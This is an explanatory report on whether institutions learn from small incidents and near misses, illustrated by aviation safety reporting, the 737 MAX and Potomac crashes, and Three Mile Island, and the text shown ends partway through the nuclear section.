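# Did Handling Small Incidents Prepare Institutions for Large Crises? Aviation, Nuclear Power, Finance, SARS and AI

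## What does it mean for small incidents to prepare an institution for a large crisis?

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport at night misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

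An institution that handles small failures may learn from them and be better prepared for larger ones, or it may conclude that it can cope with anything. Four fields have a long enough record to test both possibilities: civil aviation, with its systems for reporting incidents; nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania; banking and its regulators in the years before the 2008 crisis; and public health in East Asia between SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, and COVID-19. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because OpenAI and others defend the gradual release of increasingly capable systems by arguing that society can learn from small problems before it faces large ones.

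In this report, an *incident* is an unwanted event that causes little or limited harm and that the institution can handle with its ordinary means. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a last safeguard. A *precursor* is an earlier, smaller event that followed part of the same causal sequence as a later disaster. The United flight was a near miss when it happened and became a precursor only when TWA 514 crashed. People always apply that label afterwards, which is one reason warnings look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. A *catastrophe* is an event so large that the ordinary means of response fail or are disabled too. The crash of TWA 514 was terrible, but it was not a catastrophe in this sense because the rescue services and accident investigators could still do their work.

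"Small" is a relative word here. At Three Mile Island, part of the reactor core melted, and the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. Both were grave when they happened, and they look small only beside Chernobyl, Fukushima and COVID-19. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (2000) made the same point in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, writing that the sudden loss of 50 homes would be a catastrophe for a small village but may not even be a disaster for a metropolitan area.

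### What an incident can leave behind

The most obvious thing an incident can leave is knowledge of its causes, if somebody works out why it happened and writes it down. It can also leave standing capacity, meaning trained people, laws, equipment, data and routines that stay in place, ready for the next time. A third effect, which is harder to see, is that the people in charge can become more willing to act early, before anyone knows how bad the new event will be, because they remember the harm that waiting did them.

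An institution can easily have one of these without the others. United had warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles, but there was no routine for passing the warning to TWA, whose pilots needed it. Capacity decays as stockpiles expire and trained staff retire, and every year somebody has to defend the cost of something nobody has used. Willingness to act becomes visible only in the first days of the next event. Past incidents can strengthen or weaken it, since a government that waited and got away with it has learned to wait. Handling small incidents well can also leave an institution with *false confidence*, a belief in its own safety that is not justified for larger events.

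Organisations do not always learn from incidents. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on how organisations learn from failure. It defines this learning as a process in which people identify an event, analyse its causes, and then find and implement solutions that prevent a repeat. The process can fail at any step. People may lack the information or time to analyse what happened, fear punishment for reporting it, or lack the skill to change what they do. Outcomes differ greatly between fields. According to the review, over about 25 years the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50 percent and the risk of train accidents by 70 percent, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350 percent. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, and other researchers dispute the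 figure. Dahlin and colleagues still interpret the hospital record as showing little or no improvement, even though hospitals had many errors to learn from.

They also separate the process from its outcome, since a sound procedure can end badly and a faulty one can end well. They call the second case a "spurious success". The United flight fits this description because the crew acted on a wrong reading of the clearance and landed safely. Anyone who judged the approach by its result would have found nothing to correct.

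### Preventing a disaster and responding to one

Handling a small incident may help an institution prevent a disaster without helping it respond to one, or the reverse. A pilot's report of a confusing chart can lead to a better chart and prevent a crash, but it gives rescuers no practice in searching for a crashed plane. Health officials who contain an outbreak get practice in tracing contacts and isolating patients, but this does little to stop the next virus from passing from animals to people. Aviation's record is therefore mostly evidence about prevention and East Asia's mostly about response, while nuclear power and finance involve both.

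Prevention and response can work against each other. If an operator's reactors almost never fail, its staff have little experience of managing a real failure. Prevention is also easier to evaluate where events are frequent, because good prevention shows up as a falling rate. Nobody can judge a response to a large event until one happens, and then there is only a single case and people disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

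### The case for small losses

The best-known argument that small failures are worth having comes from *Learning Through Failure: The Strategy of Small Losses* (1992), by the organisational scholar Sim Sitkin. Sitkin argues that long success makes an organisation complacent and narrows what its members look for. A small loss interrupts this by drawing attention to a problem while the damage is still small. It prompts people to search for a cause without frightening them so badly that they focus on defending themselves.

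Sitkin did not claim this for every failure. Cannon and Edmondson (2005), in *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, restate his five conditions for an "intelligent" one:

- It results from thoughtfully planned action, so that people know what they expected and can compare it with what they got.
- Its outcome was genuinely uncertain; otherwise there was little to find out.
- It is modest in scale, so that the organisation survives to use the lesson.
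- People respond to it with alacrity, before they forget the details or repeat the mistake.
- It happens in a domain familiar enough for them to tell which of the many possible causes mattered.

These conditions fit experiments better than accidents such as Three Mile Island, which nobody planned. Only the last three are of much use for unplanned events, and they make it hard to reason from small events to large ones. A more modest and familiar failure is easier to learn from, but it is also less like a catastrophe.

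Small failures can still prepare an institution for a large disaster that looks nothing like them, if they are precursors to it. When both would start in the same way, removing the cause while it is doing little damage also prevents the disaster. Cannon and Edmondson argue similarly that organisations focus too much on catastrophic failures, for which they set up commissions of inquiry, and neglect the everyday failures that were the early warnings. They cite the collapse of the Australian insurer HIH, where managers hid early problems from their own board. In their more encouraging cases, someone built a way to detect small failures. At the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, Dr Kim Adcock collected mammogram readings over a long period. Even expert readers get 10 to 15 percent of them wrong, which no one can notice from a single case, but the collected data let him give each radiologist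 feedback on their own errors. At Minneapolis Children's Hospital, Julie Morath's safety committee extended the hospital's formal studies of accidents to small near misses. In The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance*, Edmondson and Singer add that attention to small problems does most to prevent big ones where tasks are interconnected, presumably because an error in one place then spreads to the next.

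Organisations may not do this of their own accord. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more effectively from failures than from successes. That supports half of Sitkin's argument. The other half has less support, because according to the management magazine strategy+business, the same research shows that organisations are poor at learning from near misses and small failures. A valve that stuck and then opened is easier to ignore than a failed launch. The management scholar Rita McGrath points to one reason people might also keep quiet about it, which is that executives raised on "management by exception" find any failure intolerable. In a release from the University of Colorado Denver, Desai advised organisations to analyse small failures and near misses rather than wait for major ones. The finding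 does not refute Sitkin, who was recommending a strategy, but it does mean that the benefit has to come from deliberate work, and that having had many incidents is poor evidence of having learned from them.

More failure is not always better, either. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sunkee Lee and colleagues studied more than 300 surgeons and found that a surgeon's performance improved as failures accumulated, up to a point, and then declined.

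The way researchers measure learning also limits what the evidence can show. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) sets out the model that many of the statistical studies share. It treats the likelihood that an organisation fails at a given moment as a function of its cumulative past successes and failures, control variables and a random error. If failures become less likely as past failures accumulate, with past successes held constant, researchers count that as learning from failure. But the past failures and the later ones are of the same kind. For example, researchers use failed launches to predict the outcomes of later launches, and patient deaths to predict the outcomes of later operations. Such a result can be sound without showing whether an organisation that has become good at avoiding ordinary failures would cope with an extraordinary one.

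### The case that catastrophes differ in kind

Quarantelli, who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, thought that scale changes the task. By his account, less than a decade of field research was enough to establish that a disaster is more than a big accident. In a disaster, organisations must suddenly work with many strangers. At one major fire in Canada, nearly 350 organisations turned up, among them 31 fire departments and 41 churches, hospitals and schools. Organisations also lose some of their autonomy. Hospitals lower the standard of care for each patient so they can treat more of them, and authorities requisition private goods and buildings without the usual procedures. Everyday emergencies involve none of this, so handling them gives organisations no practice at it.

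He saw a second jump of the same sort between a disaster and a catastrophe. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or heavily damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so people could not move in with relatives nearby, as disaster victims normally do. In the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, a major disaster, the city lost less than 2 percent of its housing at worst. In a catastrophe the responders are also among the victims. Hurricane Andrew wrecked police stations, fire stations and medical centres in southern Florida, and in some catastrophes in developing countries nearly all of a town's medical or police personnel died. Most everyday functions, from schools to telephones, stop at the same time. Neighbouring communities, which would ordinarily send help, need help themselves and compete for what arrives.

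He returned to the subject after Hurricane Katrina flooded 80 percent of New Orleans in 2005. In the later essay *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, he added two more differences, the much larger role of national media and the direct involvement of top politicians. He also observed that local plans almost always assume a disaster rather than a catastrophe. This matters because most of the capacity an institution gains from small incidents is useful only if it survives the crisis, and a trained fire crew can do little without a station, a radio or a road.

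Quarantelli qualified the argument. He found that individuals and families behave much the same in both kinds of event. They seldom panic, and survivors do most of the early search and rescue. The differences are larger for organisations, and larger still for nations. He also conceded that even plans for a catastrophe should stay as close as possible to everyday ways of doing things, since people respond better when their tasks are more familiar. His evidence comes mainly from storms, earthquakes and other events that physically destroy a place. A banking panic does no such damage, so we need the record of 2008, rather than an analogy with hurricanes, to establish whether it disables its responders in a comparable way.

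Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt, who have trained emergency leaders at Harvard for more than two decades, instead use novelty to distinguish a crisis from a routine emergency, in *Against Desperate Peril* (2007) and later work. A routine emergency can be very large. The United States fights thousands of wildland fires a year, and its agencies have the people, plans and equipment for them because they have fought so many. Tom LoBianco's account of their programme, written for the Harvard Kennedy School, lists three ways an event becomes a crisis. It may exceed in scale anything responders prepared for, as the Los Angeles fires of 2025 did. It may be without precedent, like COVID-19. Or several emergencies may strike together, as when an earthquake and a tsunami in Japan led to the nuclear disaster at Fukushima.

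Small incidents and large crises call for opposite habits, which *Managing Crises* (Howitt and Leonard, 2009) calls "Mode R" and "Mode C". In Mode R, leaders draw on deep expertise, give orders down a hierarchy and carry out existing plans fast. In Mode C, nobody is an expert on the whole situation, so leaders have to improvise, consult widely and accept that some of their decisions will be mistakes. The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had to bring together officials from five states and about 50 federal agencies, including the State Department in case oil washed up in Cuba. Mode R may be insufficient in such a case, and sometimes it does harm.

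This is a stronger claim than Quarantelli's. He argues that a catastrophe may destroy what an institution has built, whereas Leonard and Howitt argue that a practised routine can survive intact and lead people the wrong way. Their evidence is largely case studies, more than 60 counting research reports. Case studies are good at showing how a trained response goes wrong, but they cannot show how often that happens compared with how often training helps. Leonard and Howitt want leaders who are "ambidextrous", and they do not tell anyone to stop practising.

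Much then depends on someone recognising whether an event is a routine emergency or a crisis. Health authorities at first mistook COVID-19 for a more familiar kind of outbreak. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) describes a spectrum of increasing novelty from routine emergency to crisis, so there may be no clear moment when the existing plan stops suiting the event. The people who have to recognise the change are usually those their organisations promoted for handling routine emergencies well.

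## Did aviation's incident reporting prevent large accidents?

TWA Flight 514 was at 7,000 feet and about 44 miles from Dulles when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude restriction. The captain told his first officer that 1,800 feet was the minimum, and they started down. The overhead view on their approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the mountainous ground ahead, but the side view, which covered only the last few miles, gave 1,800. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent. The crew discussed it and decided that the clearance had lifted the restriction, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the accident by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation and runs its air traffic control. The crew and the controller each believed the other was responsible for monitoring the plane's altitude.

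The United crew that made the same mistake six weeks earlier had told their airline. United had an anonymous safety programme, according to the official accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. The airline looked into the event and agreed with the Dulles tower that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. United then sent a notice to its own pilots but, by the FAA's account, saw no need to send the agency any recommendations. Despite the agreement, controllers gave TWA 514 its clearance 44 miles out.

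Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system that the crash led to, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article by the American pilots' association AOPA, that United had told the FAA about the confusing language and that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. Whether or not United warned the FAA, military and civil aviation officials had been complaining about unclear clearances for years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents, listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion among the factors that contributed to the crash.

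A reporting system can make sure a warning like United's reaches the people who need it, but it has much less influence over how they respond.

### How a report travels

The FAA made its first attempt at incident reporting in April 1975, when it invited pilots and controllers to report problems directly to the agency. After six months it had received no reports. Pilots had reason to keep quiet because the FAA could suspend their licences. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that another organisation would have to receive the reports, and proposed NASA, which had no power to punish pilots and already had researchers studying human error at its Ames centre in California. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, won an internal fight for strong immunity for people who filed reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

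A pilot who misreads a clearance, descends too early and climbs back can report the mistake to NASA. Controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can file reports too. The FAA cannot use the pilot's report to take action against her. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and she has had no other violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

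At least two analysts read each report and identify the hazard. If the hazard falls into one of seven urgent categories, NASA can send an alert to the FAA or whoever else can deal with the problem. The staff remove everything that identifies the pilot, replace the airport's name with the invented code ZZZ, and add the report to a database, which they search for patterns. About 7 percent of reports end up in the public version. By 2018, after more than a million reports, ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity, according to AOPA.

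An ASRS alert helped fix a problem at a solar power plant in the California desert, which the FAA had approved but whose mirrors were blinding pilots. Pilots reported the glare, ASRS issued an alert, the warnings also reached the California Energy Commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. ASRS also helped address the ambiguity that had misled the crew of TWA 514. Connell credits ASRS reports with showing why controllers should state an altitude before saying "cleared for the approach", although the FAA had already begun changing its procedures because of the crash.

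Pilots have come to trust the system. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says reports grew from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 two decades later. By 2017 the number was 94,302. About 42 percent of reports involve no broken rule, so people are not filing only to protect themselves. According to InvestigateWest, a news organisation, FAA officials told congressional investigators that they would not otherwise have known about 95 percent of the incidents reported through NASA and a related airline-run system.

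The independence that earns this trust also limits what ASRS can do. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. It depends on the FAA, the airlines and others to act. No one can use its data to calculate how often a hazard occurs, because people choose what to report, and an increase in reports can mean more danger or just more reporting.

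### What reporting contributed to the fall in accidents

Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* traces two other kinds of programme to ASRS. Under the Aviation Safety Action Programs, pilots report to their own airline, with limited immunity, and the airline can act without waiting for NASA. In flight-data monitoring, airlines collect recordings from routine flights and use software to search them for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. This can reveal problems that nobody reported, including some the pilot never noticed. A national programme called ASIAS now pools much of the information from both.

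Carl Macrae studied the people at airlines who decide which of these events matter. A review of his book *Close Calls* on the LSE's blog describes the rules that encourage staff to report errors and the rules of thumb that investigators use to interpret small departures from normal practice. In Macrae's account, good investigators care less about how an event ended than about what they had not understood before it. They might spend more time on a harmless mix-up that nobody can explain than on a frightening engine failure that the crew handled as trained. The physician Robert Wears recommended the book to hospitals, which have often copied aviation's reporting forms. He thought that discussions of the aviation model in healthcare may miss its most important points (The Hospitalist, 2016).

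In the late 1990s the FAA and the industry also set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet a White House commission's goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80 percent in ten years. The team first studied past crashes, chose the measures that would have prevented the most deaths, and persuaded airlines to adopt them. Later it added data from ordinary flights to look for risks before they caused a crash. By the FAA's figures, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without another crash on that scale.

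Incident reporting can take only part of the credit, since the FAA attributes the 83 percent to the team's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. The clearest single improvement was in preventing crews from flying sound aircraft into the ground, the most common kind of airliner crash in 1974, and it owes more to crashes than to reports. After TWA 514, the FAA gave airlines until December 1975, four months before ASRS opened, to install a device that warns pilots when they are approaching the ground too fast. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia even though its warning device was working. That crash led regulators to require a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. According to the FAA, the two devices helped cut such accidents from one in every three million flights to fewer than one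 in 20 million. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, calls the newer device a key contributor to the dramatic fall in fatal accidents.

The effect of reporting is therefore harder to measure. Nobody can count the crashes that a reworded clearance prevented, and there is no comparable American airline industry without ASRS. But reports did reveal hazards that the FAA had no other way of seeing, and people removed some of these hazards as a result. Reporting probably prevented some accidents, but this evidence does not justify giving it most of the credit for aviation's safety record.

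### Airlines learned from the near misses that frightened them

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether an airline that has had more near misses then has fewer accidents. It used records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and a Poisson regression with fixed effects, a statistical method for counts of rare events. The fixed effects in effect compare each airline with itself over time, so a carrier that was always safer than its rivals, because it had newer planes or easier routes, does not distort the result.

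They found that airlines improved after their own accidents and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

Madsen said in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from a near miss only if it fit a category they already recognised and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* (2016) lists less dramatic events in the study, including faulty cockpit displays, congestion on taxiways, false alarms and poor handling of an aircraft as it slows after landing.

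Airlines may not have become safer after a run of false alarms partly because false alarms have little to do with crashes and so offered little to learn. The study cannot fully rule this out, because it measures learning by later accidents. But some events that looked harmless clearly did matter. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in too steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, ran off the end of the runway, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. According to Georgetown University, the pilots were using a "slam dunk" approach that had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. The earlier landings had looked like successes, which is how people tend to see near misses, as Dillon and Tinsley had already found.

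Even good data can leave room for this mistake. The researchers cite a month of ground-radar records from four airports, in which no aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of doing so. This happened 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis. Atlanta had the lower rate, however, with about one such event for every 12,000 times aircraft came near each other, compared with one in 3,300 at Memphis. Even after this adjustment, a high count could mean that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are skilled at working with little space, a question the researchers raise about Atlanta. Only a collision, which reporting is meant to prevent, would settle the question.

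Airlines were learning from small events that resembled crashes they already knew about. The early signs of a new kind of large accident would not resemble a known crash, so they are less likely to alarm anyone.

### The 737 MAX between its crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew was flying a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta when the nose began to pitch down repeatedly. The cause was MCAS, software Boeing had added to the MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, which was faulty on this flight. The pilots did not know MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail, flew on by hand and landed safely.

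The crew noted some wrong instrument readings in the aircraft's log. They did not mention that a stall warning had shaken the control column for most of the flight, or which switches they had used to regain control. Mechanics worked on the faults in the log, and the next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and lost control of it, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors. As at Dulles, one crew escaped and the next was not warned, but here it happened within a day.

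The period after the crash is more troubling, because the problem was known by then. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway tail motor. About a month later its engineers estimated that, if nobody changed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal accidents over an assumed service life of about 45 years, or roughly one every three years. The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The pilots had used the switches described in the directive but still could not save the aircraft. The public learned of the estimate only that December, when a House committee released it.

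The FAA's decision was less absurd than it looks from the number alone. The estimate was for a future fleet of thousands, and only a few hundred were flying, so the expected number of crashes in the months before the fix was well below one. But that calculation depended on assumptions about how pilots would react to a failure they had never practised. The regulator had just learned that a basic assumption about the design was wrong, and it responded with a notice to pilots, its ordinary tool for known problems. United had done much the same in 1974. More reporting would have helped before the first crash, but between the two crashes the FAA had the information it needed and chose to wait.

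### Fifteen thousand close approaches near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac as the jet approached Washington's Reagan airport to land. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river that passed under the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter following the route exactly, at 200 feet over the eastern bank, would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing jet.

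Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the head of the NTSB, gives the investigators' full analysis. Several separate systems had recorded how often helicopters and planes came close to each other around the airport:

| What the record counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Plane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
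| Plane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Plane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Automatic cockpit commands to avoid another aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | about 15 a month |
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

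The monthly average in the first row comes to about 15,000 events in total, but the 348 passes within 500 feet are better evidence of danger. A separation of a mile is not alarming at an airport where helicopter pilots routinely avoid jets by sight, and the NTSB noted that "too close" had no standard definition.

Almost nobody had looked at these records together. The FAA had not used the radar data to count close encounters before the crash. Its automated risk system produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had its own pilots' reports but no access to the position data. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and according to the brigade's safety manager, nobody had filed a report of a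 near midair collision. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that telling operators would have done some good.

The handling of the controllers' proposals is harder to blame on poor information sharing, which better databases could fix, than the failures described above. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in about the same place. A working group of controllers from the Reagan tower then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that no one higher up explained why it had not been adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots, but the FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for aircraft moving on the ground.

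Before the collision, people had noticed a near miss, understood its cause and suggested the right remedy. The FAA did not take that section of Route 4 off the charts until 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

Part of the explanation is that controllers had managed to cope. They were under pressure to keep traffic moving at a crowded airport, and their operations manager said that making it work had become normal. They relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes told controllers he had an aircraft in sight before he could see it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB called this normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it. The tower's collision alarm had similarly become much less effective as a warning, because it sounded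 so often at Reagan that controllers were used to it. Researchers estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance.

The other part lies higher in the FAA. Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable filing safety reports, and they had filed 520 about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. Immunity can protect a controller who admits a mistake, but it gives less protection to someone who tells a manager that the airport is taking too many flights.

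This proposal came from the people who knew the airspace best and followed a specific near miss, and years of data would have supported it if anyone had checked. Still, the FAA must receive many suggestions that would have made no difference, and the right one is easy to pick out in hindsight. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists as part of the probable cause the FAA's failure to review its routes and data and to act on recommendations. The board had made the same complaint about Dulles, 25 miles away, half a century earlier. By 2025 the FAA had far more information about the danger and had still not acted on it.

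### Is the record really due to learning from incidents?

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, offers a different explanation of why flying is safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024) he starts from the standard regulators set for an airliner's most critical systems, which must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is more than 110,000 years, so no manufacturer can show by testing that a system meets the standard. Engineers have to rely on models, and on judgements about whether a test resembles real flight closely enough. Some of those judgements will be wrong in ways nobody had good reason to suspect, and this will cause accidents even if everyone does their job well. Downer calls these rational accidents.

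If that is right, we still need to explain why jets fail so rarely. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, long enough for rare, unexpected problems to show up. Engineers correct these problems, and the next model is similar enough that the corrections still apply. Reporting helps, but it works only because aircraft stay in service for so long and their designs change so little. An industry with few machines, or with machines that change quickly, could copy aviation's entire reporting system and still not get the same results.

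The 737 MAX fits this argument quite well. Most of the aircraft was an old design with an extensive service record, and the fatal weakness was in something new. The Airbus A320, which brought computer-controlled flight to ordinary airliners in 1988, also had early accidents that experience with older aircraft could not have predicted. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and their entry set a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed, killing 87 people.

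However, Downer's argument is mainly about whether machines fail, and many of the accidents in this history happened to machines that were working. The crew of TWA 514 died because of an ambiguous phrase, and the crew of the jet over the Potomac died because of a badly placed route. Aviation can correct such problems without decades of flying an unchanged aircraft. In Downer's best-known example, an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988 because small cracks had joined up in a way that engineers had not expected. Downer attributes the accident to engineering beliefs that were reasonable but wrong, whereas the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find detectable damage. Engineers also learn nothing from an aircraft's long service unless somebody reports and studies what goes wrong, so incident reporting is part of the process Downer describes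 rather than an alternative to it.

Change has not always made flying more dangerous, either. Jets with computerised controls like the A320's now have a better accident record than the previous generation, but pilots and engineers needed some years, and several fatal crashes, to learn how the new cockpits could mislead a crew. Aviation could learn this way because even its worst crashes leave investigators, regulators and almost all of the fleet intact.

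## What did nuclear power learn from Three Mile Island, and why did Fukushima still happen?

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Both plants had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The valve should open when the pressure gets too high and close when it drops. Because it stayed open, cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that after 22 minutes one operator worked out what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and the event did no damage.

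At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 percent of full power. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators had stopped, and the backup pumps could not take over because someone had left two valves closed. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within eight seconds. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because the fuel keeps producing heat, called decay heat.

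The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, although the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its position. More than 100 alarms went off, and the computer that printed them fell an hour and a half behind. As the pressure dropped, steam formed in the system and made the water level read too high. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Jimmy Carter appointed two weeks later, concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

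### The warnings that stayed in the offices

After the Davis-Besse event, a safety engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The company's safety engineers drafted a warning telling plant owners not to shut off emergency cooling, but it made little impression on other parts of the company, and nobody sent it.

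Others had noticed the problem too. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, worked out how the water level could appear to rise while the pressure fell. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Three NRC offices had looked into the Davis-Besse event and decided it held no lesson for other plants. James Creswell, an inspector in the NRC's Chicago office, disagreed. He kept raising it with his superiors, and in early March 1979 he got a meeting with two of the NRC's commissioners. On 29 March, the day after the accident, one of them, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report.

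United Airlines had warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles, but here the manufacturer, the regulator and another power company all had the warning and none of them passed it to the people who ran the other reactors. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, this kind of valve had failed eleven times before, and the industry had not shared that experience either.

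The NRC gave priority to licensing new plants and had few staff to study what was happening at the 65 already running. In early 1979 it was considering 133 general safety issues, so Creswell's was competing with many others for attention. The NRC also worried mainly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe, although a major government study in the mid-1970s had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. Using that study's figures, the President's Commission concluded that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in the roughly 400 reactor-years it had accumulated by the time of the accident.

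An earlier near miss had also given the NRC some reassurance. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some foam sealant. The fire destroyed well over a thousand cables and disabled one reactor's entire emergency cooling system, but other equipment kept enough water in the core. An NRC review group correctly attributed the good outcome to "defence in depth", the principle of having several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC tightened its fire rules, but Walker shows that it did not treat the poor staff training and vague emergency plans as problems that other plants might share, and both were problems again at Three Mile Island.

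### What the industry and its regulator built

The companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its leaders later told the NRC that many people in the industry had seen the need for it by April and May, within weeks of the accident. Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* explains that the companies acted out of self-interest as well as for the public's sake, because they believed a disaster at one plant would hurt every other company that owned a reactor. Joseph Rees used the phrase "hostages of each other" for this in the title of his 1994 book about the industry.

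INPO regularly sends a team to each plant to watch how people work. The team includes staff from other power companies, who take home what they learn; in 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments like these. The team compares the plant with standards that the industry helped write and that are often stricter than the law, then gives it a numerical grade. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not the public, and at a closed session every year it shows the executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst.

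A bad evaluation can also cost a company money. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the industry's mutual insurer can read the evaluations to look for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says insurers also use the ratings to set premiums. If a company refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership, which would make it hard to get the insurance it needs to keep operating. By 2007 INPO had never had to suspend a member.

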